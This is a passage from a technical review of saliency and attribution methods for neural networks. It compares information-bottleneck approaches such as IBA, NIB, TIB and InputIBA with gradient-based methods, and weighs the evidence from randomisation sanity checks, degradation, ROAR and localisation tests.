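Zhu and colleagues also tested FastIG, a fast form of integrated gradients. Its image confidence drop on Conceptual Captions was 10.5, against 0.94 for NIB. Since NIB is itself a form of integrated gradients, this gap cannot be due to a general weakness of gradients. A likelier cause is that NIB scores the 49 large image patches in CLIP's hidden layer, whereas integrated gradients normally scores individual pixels. Keeping only the best pixels may leave scattered dots instead of the recognisable pieces of the picture that patches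 preserve.

### The choice of layer and the number of steps

NIB removes β but still requires the user to choose a layer. Zhu and colleagues tested layers 2 to 9, using ten steps along the path. These are some of their results on ImageNet:

| Layer | Image confidence drop | Text confidence drop |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.69 | 2.37 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 3.50 |
| 7 | 0.89 | 1.47 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.42 |

The text result is almost six times better at layer 9 than at layer 3. Changing M2IB's β from 0.01 to 0.9 had a smaller effect, multiplying its text confidence drop by 3.8. For images, layer 9 is worse than layers 3 and 6 on all three datasets. Zhu and colleagues recommend layer 9 as generally the best, which is true for text but not for images. Their claim to have eliminated dependence on hyperparameters therefore applies only to β.

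As the number of steps rose from 5 to 20, the confidence drop for text rose from 0.21 to 0.47 on Conceptual Captions and from 0.38 to 0.83 on Flickr8k. The image results barely changed. The rise for text is puzzling because more steps should approximate the integral more accurately, so the results should stabilize. Zhu and colleagues describe the change for text on Conceptual Captions as a slight improvement, although a higher confidence drop is worse.

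Layer normalisation may be part of the explanation, because it largely cancels the factor λ. If the features have standard deviation 1 and the denominator includes the usual constant of 0.00001, the normalised features keep 99.95% of their full size at λ = 0.1 and 69% at λ = 0.003. Part of the change in the output may therefore happen so close to λ = 0 that evenly spaced steps miss it. Whatever the cause, the best text scores came from the coarsest approximations, so they are not evidence that the exact integral gives good explanations.

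In 2025, Hong's group proposed CoIBA, an extension of IBA that places bottlenecks in several layers, so the map no longer depends on a single layer. The user must still choose the layers, and Murphy's objection to bottlenecks added after training also applies.

### Mismatched captions and TIB

M2IB and NIB both assume that the caption matches the image. In *TIB*, Huang, Liu and Jiao argue that it often doesn't. Image-caption datasets from the web contain many poor matches, and a search that tries to preserve the similarity between image and caption will highlight something even if the caption describes a different picture.

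Their method, the Tempered Information Bottleneck (TIB), adds a small network that predicts how unreliable each pair is. It expresses this as a variance σ²(x), with one value per example. A high variance reduces the pressure to preserve the similarity, and a separate term penalises high variances so that the program cannot declare every pair unreliable. The same quantity sets the amount of noise:

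Z = λR + σ(x)·(1 − λ)ε

where ε has a standard deviation of 1.

In the paper's ablation tests, replacing the predicted variance with random values reduced the percentage of examples with increased confidence by 3.6 points for matching captions and 4.7 points for one kind of mismatched caption. Reversing the predictions, so that reliable pairs counted as unreliable, reduced that percentage by 8.4 points for the same mismatched captions.

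High variance does not always indicate a mismatch. When the researchers rewrote captions to be vaguer but still correct, the variance started high but fell with more optimisation steps, whereas it stayed high for mismatched captions. With few steps, the method may therefore fail to distinguish a difficult caption from a wrong one.

Huang, Liu and Jiao also report that TIB is less sensitive to β than competing methods. But they tested only values from 0.0001 to 0.1, and much of M2IB's deterioration in Zhu and colleagues' study occurred above 0.1. Huang and colleagues say, without giving figures, that different learning rates and longer searches made no significant difference.

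Changing the noise for each example makes bits harder to compare. Suppose a feature has a variance of 1 and the mask is 0.5. With σ(x) = 1, the noisy feature carries 0.5 bits about the original. With σ(x) = 2, it carries 0.16 bits, although the feature and the mask are the same. Two images could therefore differ in bits because their captions differ in predicted reliability.

Suppressing the map for a mismatched caption is also debatable as a fix. If CLIP gives a picture of a dog and the caption "a red bus" a similarity of 0.2, something in the picture produced that number, and a user looking for CLIP's mistakes would want to see it. TIB is more useful to someone who wants to locate what a caption describes and needs a warning when the caption is wrong.

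### How much do the maps vary?

Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that IBA's maps may vary slightly between runs because the search uses random noise. Zhu and colleagues argue that the noise creates many local optima, so different runs can reach different solutions. Neither group measures the variation, but Zhu and colleagues' paper lists M2IB's ImageNet results twice, apparently at the same β. The image confidence drop is 1.16 in one table and 1.20 in the other, and the text confidence drops are 2.60 and 2.54. If these come from separate runs, averages over the dataset vary by 2% to 4%, and the maps of single images probably vary more.

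*TIB* reports variation across five random seeds. The test measures the overlap between the highlighted area and the object that the caption describes, on a version of the RefCOCO dataset with matching captions and two kinds of mismatched ones. These are the results in per cent, with standard deviations:

| Method | Matching captions | Selective-bias captions | Perturbation-bias captions |
|---|---|---|---|
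| Grad-CAM | 8.9 ± 3.3 | 7.4 ± 3.3 | 5.4 ± 3.2 |
| FastIG | 11.9 ± 2.9 | 9.8 ± 2.8 | 7.1 ± 2.7 |
| NIB | 12.0 ± 2.1 | 9.7 ± 2.0 | 7.1 ± 2.0 |
| M2IB | 14.2 ± 2.2 | 11.8 ± 2.1 | 8.7 ± 2.1 |
| TIB | 16.3 ± 1.0 | 14.2 ± 1.0 | 11.8 ± 1.0 |

TIB has the highest overlap and the smallest spread across seeds. Grad-CAM varies the most, although it involves no random search, and NIB, which Zhu and colleagues designed to be deterministic, varies almost as much as M2IB. The seeds evidently changed something besides the search, perhaps the selection of examples or captions. NIB and FastIG have nearly the same overlap, although their image confidence drops differed by a factor of 11 in Zhu and colleagues' study.

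None of these figures measures the effect of a small change to the image, the kind of instability that attacks on gradient maps exploit. Neither Schulz and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues tested this, and the mismatched captions in *TIB* are changes to the text. A fair test of IBA would have to run it several times on the unchanged image to see how much its results already vary, then count only variation beyond that as instability. IBA averages its gradients over noisy copies, so it may well resist small changes better than a plain gradient, as SmoothGrad can. But an attacker could probably still target it, because each step of its search is differentiable.

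## What do parameter randomisation tests show about each family?

An attribution map can be stable because the method makes little use of the network. An edge detector, for example, gives very stable maps, but they are the same for every network. Parameter randomisation tests check for this problem by replacing learned weights with random ones and seeing whether the map changes. Maps made with true gradients or IBA change, while maps from several forms of modified backpropagation barely do. These results are evidence against some modified backpropagation rules, but they give no reason to prefer information-theoretic methods to gradient-based ones.

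### Random weights and shuffled labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two versions of the weight test. Cascading randomisation starts at the output layer and works towards the input, replacing the weights of one more layer with random values at each stage until the whole network is random. Independent randomisation does this to a single layer and leaves the others unchanged, which shows whether the map depends on that layer.

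In a separate data randomisation test, the experimenter shuffles the training labels and trains a second network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network does no better than guessing on new images. If a method gives both networks the same map of a CT scan, the map cannot explain how the scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

The study's largest network was Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, which the team randomised in 17 stages. The others were a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing). The team drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution and got the same results with a uniform one.

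To compare two maps, Adebayo and colleagues used the rank correlation of the scores, once with their signs and once with absolute values. They also compared the directions of edges in the maps, and computed the structural similarity index (SSIM), which later studies adopted as their main measure. SSIM compares two maps A and B window by window:

SSIM = (2μ_A·μ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) · (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

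Here μ is the mean score in the window, σ² is the variance, σ_AB is the covariance between the maps, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Identical maps have an SSIM of 1. Comparing a gradient map with pure noise gave values within 0.002 of zero on all four measures.

SSIM values between 0 and 1 are hard to interpret. Two blank windows have an SSIM of 1, because only the formula's constants remain and they cancel. If 60% of the windows are blank in both maps and the rest are unrelated, the average SSIM is about 0.6, even though the maps agree only on which windows are blank.

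### Results for gradients and Guided Backpropagation

Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both kinds of test. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not change under weight randomisation. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map. In one example, an Inception v4 network estimated a child's age from a bone X-ray. Its Guided Backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a network with completely random weights.

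That result was partly due to a bug in the code used by Adebayo's team, which *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed. The bug kept Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical when the early layers were randomised. The paper's own maps changed when the early layers were randomised, but stayed the same when only the last layer was. The evidence therefore supports the claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the later layers, which make the final decision, but not that it ignores the whole network.

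Shuffling the labels affected the comparison less. Guided Backpropagation maps changed visibly but still gave positive relevance to most of a digit, so they would have looked plausible to a user.

### The input's part in the map

Gradient × Input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. After several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised, the outline of a bird was still recognisable in both methods' maps, and the absolute scores were still correlated in rank with those from the trained model. With signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

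Multiplying by the input can produce both results. Suppose a fifth of an image's pixels are white, with a value of 1, and the rest are black, with a value of 0. Multiplying this image by two unrelated sets of random numbers, half of them negative, gives every black pixel a score of 0 both times. The rank correlation between the two resulting maps is 0.98 for absolute scores and 0 for signed scores. A user who looks only at which pixels have nonzero scores would conclude that the maps agree.

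*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) tested this explanation by leaving the factor x − x′ out of integrated gradients. For an Inception network, the maps without the factor looked random from the third randomised layer onwards, and their SSIM was almost half that of the full method. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend making maps with and without the factor to see how much of the pattern comes from the input.

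The same team fine-tuned BERT on short film reviews and found that integrated gradients maps changed with or without the factor. They conclude that text maps are more sensitive to randomisation than image maps. One reason they give is that a word's score is a sum over its embedding, in which positive and negative values tend to cancel. But they measured images with SSIM and text with cosine similarity, which accounts for sign. The signed rank correlation for images also fell to about zero after the first layer was randomised, so at least part of the difference between text and images comes from the choice of measure.

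Some of the change in an integrated gradients map may also come from computational error. Kokhlikyan and colleagues suggest that random weights make the network's function less smooth, so the same number of steps approximates the integral less accurately.

### Why relevance converges to one pattern

LRP's z⁺ rule counts only positive contributions, and two related methods, Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backpropagation, use the same rule. The division of relevance at each layer is therefore a matrix without negative entries, and the scores at the input are

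R = Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ · v

where v is the relevance at the output. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one. Such a matrix has the form C = c·γᵀ, and multiplying it by any vector v gives

C·v = c·(γᵀv)

Since γᵀv is a single number, the result is always a multiple of the same vector c. The upper layers can change only the strength or sign of the map, and scaling the map for display removes differences in strength.

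A small example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose each layer has two neurons. The first passes 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second, and the second passes on 40% and 60%. The first neuron one layer down then receives 70% of the relevance if it all starts at the first neuron, and 40% if it all starts at the second. After two layers these shares are 61% and 52%, and after five they are 57.2% and 57.0%, so the map shows almost nothing about where the relevance started.

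The theorem concerns an infinite product, but real networks have finitely many layers, and convolutions mix only neighbouring positions. To measure convergence in practice, Sixt's team passed pairs of random relevance vectors down through the network from an upper layer and computed the cosine similarity between the two results. They used 200 images and tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network. Almost all the modified methods reached a similarity of at least 0.99. With the z⁺ rule, the median exceeded 0.999999 even in the six-layer network.

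This problem also affects networks with their learned weights intact. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical, so a user could not learn from them what distinguished the two classes.

### The exceptions

Negative relevance can prevent convergence. Suppose the first neuron in the example passed on 150% and −50% of its relevance, and the second −60% and 160%. The shares received by the first neuron below would differ by 210 percentage points after one layer and by 441 after two, so the map would remain sensitive to its starting point. The growing numbers would also make the map noisier. Sixt's team found that versions of LRP with large enough negative shares did not converge and gave rather noisy maps.

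LRP's simple proportional rule does not converge either, because it is equivalent to Gradient × Input in ReLU networks. DeepLIFT was the only other modified method that clearly avoided convergence. Its rule for linear layers lets positive and negative relevance affect each other, and when the researchers removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too.

Some programs use the proportional rule in the final dense layers and a converging rule in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, the combined maps passed the randomisation test in the sense that they changed. But the upper layers mainly strengthened or weakened whole areas of the map, and the details within each area stayed much the same.

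The matrix proof does not cover every failure. Guided Backpropagation's backward pass is not linear, because it sets negative signals to zero at each rectifier. Weili Nie's group showed in 2018 that, under certain conditions, Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image. Sixt's team could not prove that PatternAttribution must converge, so they relied on measurements from one set of learned patterns. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes a common explanation, that maps from modified backpropagation represent the input information used in a decision instead of scoring the input's importance. This account does not measure "information" in bits or any other unit.

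A map that ignores the later layers can still be useful. Sixt and colleagues mention research that used LRP to locate signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Local features can be enough for this task because the disease affects the whole brain and the scan contains little conflicting evidence.

### IBA's test on 200 images

Schulz and colleagues applied cascading randomisation to 200 random ImageNet images. Randomising only the final dense layer lowered the mean SSIM of IBA's maps by about 0.4, compared with more than 0.4 for SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. Guided Backpropagation and LRP maps changed little even when much of the network was random. Leon Sixt co-wrote both this study and *When Explanations Lie*, so their LRP results are not fully independent.

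IBA's response is expected, because its mask search uses gradients that pass through the final layer. The slightly larger drop for SmoothGrad and integrated gradients doesn't make them better than IBA or show that measuring in bits improves sensitivity to the weights. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reports that its masks also pass the test.

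The result for the Readout Bottleneck means little, as Schulz and colleagues acknowledge, because they did not retrain the readout network after randomising the classifier's layers. The readout network had learned to predict masks from the activations of a trained classifier, and the random layers gave it unfamiliar activations. This alone could have changed its map. A proper test would train a new readout network for each stage of randomisation, which would take far more computation.

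Two smaller uncertainties affect the Per-Sample Bottleneck results. Its maps vary between runs, so the SSIM would be below 1 even for an unchanged network, and Schulz and colleagues do not report how far below. The means and standard deviations of the features also become outdated once the randomisation reaches the bottleneck layer. Schulz and colleagues excluded PatternAttribution because they would have had to estimate its patterns again, but they do not mention updating these statistics for IBA. Neither uncertainty accounts for the contrast with Guided Backpropagation. The outdated statistics do not affect the drop of 0.4 either, because the final dense layer lies above the bottleneck.

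More importantly, this test didn't take the number of bits into account, and neither did IBA's other evaluations. Before computing SSIM, the researchers clipped the most extreme scores and rescaled each map to between 0 and 1. If the random network's map had contained almost no information but kept its shape, the result would have been no change. Comparing total bits before and after randomisation would have been more relevant to IBA's claim of an absolute scale.

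IBA's formula makes this more than a theoretical possibility. When the mask λ is small and equal everywhere, a feature's score is approximately

D ≈ λ²·(1 + z²/2)

where z is the number of standard deviations between the feature and its mean. A feature two standard deviations from its mean then scores three times as much as one at its mean, whatever the layers above compute. If random upper layers led the search to reduce λ equally everywhere, the rescaled map would still show where the activations were unusual. The feature's value would then have an effect similar to that of the input in Gradient × Input.

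The test may not be appropriate for other information measures. The noise tolerance measures of Guan's and Ma's teams describe what a hidden layer encodes, so they use only the weights up to that layer. Randomising the layers above it leaves their maps unchanged, giving an SSIM of 1. This is the correct result for a description of the hidden layer, though it would be a failure if the maps were meant to explain the prediction. Randomising the layers below would be a better test of these measures.

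### The choice of task

In many test images, the only object is the one the network has to classify. A trained network and a random one may then both respond to that object, and a good method could correctly highlight it for both. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the task is a confounder, because it determines both the test images and what the trained network learned.

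They designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's map. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to pictures of digits. They then trained one network to recognise the added shape and another to recognise the digit, each to 99% accuracy. In another, they placed two ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to classify only the object from one group of classes.

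Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the object that mattered, and both gave clearly different maps for random networks. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the sanity check gives no reason to prefer either method. They show example maps for only these two methods and do not measure the maps' similarity.

The results of Sixt's team are compatible with those of Yona and Greenfeld, who compared networks that differed in their lower layers as well as their upper ones. A network trained to ignore digits can learn to do so in its lower layers, and Guided Backpropagation will show this even if it is insensitive to the last layer. The choice of task also cannot explain why LRP gave the same map for a cat and a dog, since both maps came from one trained network and one photograph. Yona and Greenfeld's criticism weakens the claim that Guided Backpropagation reveals nothing about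 a network, but it does not show that the method explains why a network chooses one class over another.

### Why noisy maps look sensitive

A second criticism is about using SSIM to rank methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the expected SSIM between two maps is lowest when their covariance is zero, provided the covariance cannot be negative. Unrelated noise has zero covariance, so random maps get nearly ideal results.

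A method that ignores the randomised layer can still look sensitive to it if it adds new noise to the map whenever the weights change. If the noise has nine times the variance of the unchanged pattern and the means are equal, the SSIM is about 0.1. A second method, which adds no noise, has an SSIM of about 0.5 if half of its map's variance changes in response to the weights. The first method therefore looks much more sensitive than the second, although its pattern didn't respond to the weights.

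This may explain some of the good results for gradients, because shattered gradients in ReLU networks statistically resemble noise. Their fluctuations are real derivatives that depend on the weights, so plain gradients rightly pass the test. But a lower SSIM doesn't mean that their maps are more faithful than another method's. Binder and colleagues started from the discrepancy between the randomisation results and their occlusion test, in which Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did better than plain gradients.

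### How much should a map change?

Randomising the upper layers leaves the lower layers unchanged, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, no upper layer can use it, and its score should be zero both before and after randomisation. In residual networks, the skip connections also carry the old signal past a randomised layer. When Binder's team randomised one convolution near the end of ResNet-34, the logits before and after were clearly correlated, and the LRP maps hardly changed.

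Strong activations also tend to keep their influence. Binder and colleagues consider a neuron with random weights that receives some strong inputs and some weak ones, where every strong input is at least K times as large as any weak one. If the strong inputs have a positive total effect, the probability that the weak ones exceed it is at most

P = ½ − (1/π)·arctan(K/√r)

where r is the number of weak inputs divided by the number of strong ones. With K = 5 and equal numbers, P is 6%. With 25 times as many weak inputs, it is 25%. A strongly active region is therefore likely to stay prominent in the map, unless the weakly active area is very large. The proof covers one neuron, and for whole networks the team relies on experiments.

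These arguments justify some similarity, but not identical maps for two different classes. They matter most for intermediate scores. An SSIM of 0.6 could be appropriate after randomising one layer, but judging that requires knowing how much the network's behaviour changed.

Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation ought to respond to changed weights, but they recommend using the test only to detect whether there is an effect, not to rank methods that pass. A pass shows that a map depends at least partly on the randomised weights, but not that it identifies the right features. For example, a program could seed a random-number generator with the network's weights and print the numbers as a map. It would pass easily, even though its maps would have nothing to do with the prediction.

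A small change to a method can also turn a failure into a pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) adds a step that sets a pixel's score to zero unless the score for the chosen label stands out from those for the other labels. With this step, both Gradient × Input and LRP pass. The last layer helps determine how the labels' scores compare at each pixel, so randomising it changes which scores remain. The step may improve the map by removing irrelevant pixels, but the pass alone doesn't show that it does.

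### Attempts at repair

Binder and colleagues suggest comparing maps only at pixels to which the network can respond, and leaving out whatever passes through skip connections. They admit that these corrections are hard to define for networks in general. Corrections designed for one architecture might not work for another, and the main attraction of the original test was that it applied to every architecture.

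In 2024, Anna Hedström's group proposed two more general fixes to the test. The first averages each map over noisy copies of the input before comparing it, which reduces the effect of noise on the result. However, averaging gradients this way is SmoothGrad, so a user who applies this version to plain gradients is testing SmoothGrad instead.

The second repair measures the complexity of the maps instead of their similarity. It checks whether the entropy of the scores is higher for a completely random network than for the trained one. This avoids SSIM and needs only one randomised network, but it assumes that a random network should have a more complex map, which is doubtful for IBA. If no region helps a random network predict the target, the information penalty may leave the map almost blank. That would be a reasonable response, even though the map would be less complex.

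Binder and colleagues note that starting the randomisation at the input instead would remove the strong activations that otherwise persist from the lower layers. However, the test would then measure something different, because it would no longer isolate the layers that make the final decision.

### Later uses

The original results still influence how researchers describe attribution methods. Sarpong and Commey say that methods that change the backpropagation rule typically fail sanity checks, and give Guided Backpropagation as their example. That is fair for Guided Backpropagation, but DeepLIFT and the proportional LRP rule show that a method with a modified rule can pass.

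In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) applied the test to HiT, a new architecture that restricts a vision transformer so that each logit is a sum of contributions from separate image patches. These contributions form the map. The maps changed under randomisation, but randomising the last layer would almost inevitably change them somewhat, because the final classifier's weights directly enter every patch's score.

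Results for one network may not carry over to another. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) compared Guided Backpropagation, integrated gradients and a SmoothGrad version of each on three networks that locate and name objects in photographs. For each combination of method and network, they inspected maps of 15 detections and gave points for signs of sensitivity to random weights.

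| Network | Guided Backpropagation, both versions | Integrated gradients, both versions |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the network than on the attribution method. Their table supports this for two of the networks, but for Faster R-CNN the choice of method made a large difference. Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals at ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so the method behaves like a plain gradient on that network. Its good result there comes from the architecture and is not a reason to rely on it for explaining a ReLU network.

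## Which family identifies important features better in direct tests?

An attribution map can depend on every weight in a network and still highlight the wrong pixels, so researchers also test the scores directly. They remove high-scoring pixels to see whether the prediction fails, or check whether high scores fall on the object the network has to recognise. In these tests, IBA is about as good as the best gradient-based method at ranking image regions and clearly better at locating objects. But most of the results come from the inventors of bottleneck methods, and the tests have serious flaws.

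### Three ways to test a map

The degradation test divides the image into square tiles and ranks them by the sum of their scores. Schulz and colleagues replace one tile after another with a constant value and record the probability of the target class at each step. They do this once starting with the highest-scoring tile and once starting with the lowest. With a good map, the probability falls quickly in the first case and slowly in the second, and the test score is the area between the two curves. They rescale each probability p(y|x) to

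s(x) = (p(y|x) − b) / (t − b)

where t is the network's average top-1 probability on intact images and b is its average output on fully degraded ones. If t = 0.75 and b = 0.05, a probability of 0.40 becomes 0.5. A random ranking scores 0.

Networks are sensitive to small disturbances, so removing a tile can lower the probability even if the tile contained nothing meaningful. Using both orders guards against this problem, because removing the lowest-scoring tiles first favors maps that find regions sufficient for the classification.

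Sensitivity-n, proposed by Marco Ancona's group, removes n randomly chosen pixels, adds up their scores and compares the sum with the fall in the class's logit. Repeating this with many random sets T gives a correlation:

corr( Σ_{i in T} R_i , S(x) − S(x without T) )

Here R_i is the score of pixel i and S is the logit. For a model that computes a weighted sum, Gradient × Input has a correlation of exactly 1, because each pixel's score equals the drop in output when that pixel is removed. Schulz and colleagues used 100 random sets for each set size n and averaged the correlations over 1,000 images. When they removed individual pixels, every method scored in the bottom tenth of the scale. This is probably because scattered pixels sample the whole picture evenly, so every set removes nearly the same total score. Removing 8 × 8 tiles instead spread the results over the bottom 30% of the scale.

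The bounding-box test uses rectangles that people drew around the objects in ImageNet photographs. If a rectangle contains n pixels, the score is the proportion of the n pixels rated most relevant that lie inside it. Schulz and colleagues used 11,849 images in which the rectangle covered less than a third of the picture. The test measures agreement with people about where the object is, so a map that correctly showed a classifier relying on snow to recognise huskies would do badly.

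### IBA's lead over gradient methods

The table gives results for 8 × 8 tiles and for bounding boxes. Higher is better in every column.

| Method | Degradation, ResNet-50 | Degradation, VGG-16 | Boxes, ResNet-50 | Boxes, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Plain gradient | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.259 | 0.276 |
| Simonyan's saliency map | 0.287 | 0.326 | 0.363 | 0.393 |
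| Integrated gradients | 0.401 | 0.420 | 0.372 | 0.396 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.485 | 0.438 | 0.439 | 0.399 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.491 | 0.460 | 0.388 | 0.373 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | 0.510 | 0.465 | 0.399 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.565 | 0.555 | 0.468 | 0.419 |
| IBA, β = 1/k | 0.573 | 0.581 | 0.606 | 0.566 |
| IBA, β = 10/k | 0.572 | 0.582 | 0.620 | 0.593 |
| IBA, β = 100/k | 0.534 | 0.542 | 0.574 | 0.568 |
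| IBA, Readout Bottleneck | 0.536 | 0.490 | 0.484 | 0.437 |

The plain gradient's score of 0.002 is not representative of gradient methods in general. Its positive and negative derivatives largely cancel when the test sums them within a tile. Simonyan's saliency map avoids this cancellation by using absolute values, and it scores 0.287.

IBA's lead in the degradation test is small. On ResNet-50 it leads Guided Grad-CAM by 0.008, and with 14 × 14 tiles Guided Grad-CAM leads 0.577 to 0.573. Schulz and colleagues also tuned IBA's settings on this test, while the other methods ran with the settings their inventors suggested. Changing β from 10/k to 100/k lowers IBA's score by 0.038, so tuning could account for a lead of 0.008. The tile size used where IBA leads may also help it, because it matches IBA's grid exactly.

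The bounding-box result is stronger. IBA scores 0.152 higher than the best competing method on both networks (on VGG-16, that method is a version of LRP, which scores 0.441). Even with the worst of the three β values, IBA's lead is more than 0.1. The tuning did not use bounding boxes, so it could have improved this result only indirectly.

In the Sensitivity-n test, IBA with β = 10/k did best on both networks once the test removed more than about 2,000 pixels. When the test removed few pixels, Occlusion did best. Occlusion covers one patch at a time and records the fall in output. With 8 × 8 patches, its scores are almost exactly what the test measures.

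Guided Backpropagation scores 0.491 in the degradation test, slightly above SmoothGrad, although it fails randomisation tests. Guided Grad-CAM, which comes within 0.008 of IBA, fails them too. A method can do well in the degradation test and still fail randomisation tests because most ImageNet photographs show one main object, and covering that object lowers the probability of its class however the method found it. A person who circled the object without seeing the network would probably do well. The degradation test therefore doesn't show that a map explains why the network chose one class over another.

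### InputIBA's scores

Zhang and colleagues tested InputIBA, their version of IBA that assigns scores at the input, on insertion and deletion. The deletion test blackens pixels in order, starting with the highest-scoring, and measures the area under the curve of the network's output, so lower is better. The insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so higher is better. They used VGG-16 and averaged the results over 2,000 ImageNet photographs.

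They also proposed a localisation measure called the effective heat ratio. At each of a series of thresholds, it divides the total score inside the bounding box by the number of pixels above the threshold anywhere in the image. The final value is the area under the curve of these ratios.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Effective heat ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| InputIBA | 0.710 | 0.045 | 0.476 |
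| IBA | 0.713 | 0.090 | 0.356 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.703 | 0.133 | 0.283 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.676 | 0.135 | 0.421 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.529 | 0.132 | 0.421 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.430 | 0.196 | 0.183 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.358 | 0.210 | 0.155 |

Extremal Perturbation searches for a smooth mask of a given size that preserves the prediction, and DeepSHAP approximates Shapley values.

InputIBA clearly leads on deletion, but on insertion it is level with IBA and Grad-CAM, given standard errors of 0.004 to 0.005. Grad-CAM and integrated gradients both use gradients, yet their insertion scores differ by 0.345, while those of Grad-CAM and IBA differ by 0.010. Whether a method uses information or gradients therefore seems to matter less here than other design choices, such as whether it scores regions in a hidden layer or individual pixels.

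The effective heat ratio also has a weakness, which Zhang and colleagues illustrate with two maps. The first gives every pixel in the box a score of 1 and every other pixel 0, while the second gives the pixels in the box only 0.25. The second map gets a lower ratio, even though scaling both maps to the same maximum would remove the difference between them. The ratio therefore favours maps with many values near the top of their scale, and a mask like InputIBA's may have an advantage for that reason alone.

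Zhang and colleagues also used Remove and Retrain (ROAR), a test by Sara Hooker's group. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels from all training and test images, trains a new network on what is left and measures its accuracy. If the accuracy falls sharply, the removed pixels presumably mattered. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy for integrated gradients, DeepSHAP and Guided Backpropagation did not fall until 70% of the pixels were gone. It fell earlier for IBA, InputIBA, Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation, and Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation did slightly better than the two IBA methods.

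Zhang and colleagues report that InputIBA, LIME and integrated gradients all did well at identifying important words in film reviews. The weakness of integrated gradients on photographs therefore evidently doesn't extend to all kinds of input.

### Medical images and text

In *Information Bottleneck Attribution for Visual Explanations of Diagnosis and Prognosis*, Demir, Irmakci and colleagues (2021) compared IBA with Grad-CAM on lung CT scans. They trained a network on 1,110 scans to separate healthy patients from patients with Covid-19, without showing it where the lesions were. Four physicians who had never seen the dataset compared the two methods' maps on 30 scans. They preferred IBA in most cases and rated most of its maps as satisfactory at locating lesions. Grad-CAM tended to highlight too much, while IBA tended to cover too little of the affected area, which Demir and colleagues attribute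 to IBA's information penalty.

These ratings measure how well the maps match lesions. The classifier was wrong on 26% of the test scans, so a faithful map should sometimes highlight something other than the lesions. Demir and colleagues also call IBA more robust than Grad-CAM. Their evidence for robustness across architectures is two scans on which IBA highlighted similar regions with two different networks, which is far too few to support the claim.

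*Pixel-Level Explanation of Multiple Instance Learning Models in Biomedical Single Cell Images* (Sadafi, Adonkina and colleagues, 2023) compared Grad-CAM, LRP, IBA and InputIBA on images of white blood cells. The network takes all of a patient's cell images as input and predicts the subtype of leukaemia. One dataset covered 106 patients. The other had 81,214 cell images from 242 people, including healthy donors.

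| Dataset | Best in ROAR | Best in insertion and deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 106 patients | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |
| 242 people | LRP and IBA | InputIBA and LRP |

Sadafi and colleagues conclude that the best method depends heavily on the dataset. Two of them, Ashkan Khakzar and Nassir Navab, also helped develop InputIBA, so the study is not fully independent, but it does not favour their method. The datasets are small for this purpose. Each test set was a fifth of its dataset, or about 21 patients for the smaller one. Accuracy was 65% and 68%, and a single patient could change the figure for the smaller set by almost five percentage points.

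*Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* tested IBA on text. The researchers had no part in inventing IBA, but they were proposing their own adaptation of it. They removed words from the input of the original BERT model, without the bottleneck, so noise added during the search could not directly lower the probabilities. The bottleneck beat integrated gradients and LIME on film reviews and sentence pairs but lost to both on news topics.

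### What the shape of a hole reveals

ROAR assumes that a retrained network can use only the pixels that remain. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), the researchers show that it can also read the class from the shape of the removed region. Let C be the class, M the mask that marks the removed pixels and x′ the altered image. Then

I(x′;C) = I(C;x′|M) + I(C;M) − I(C;M|x′)

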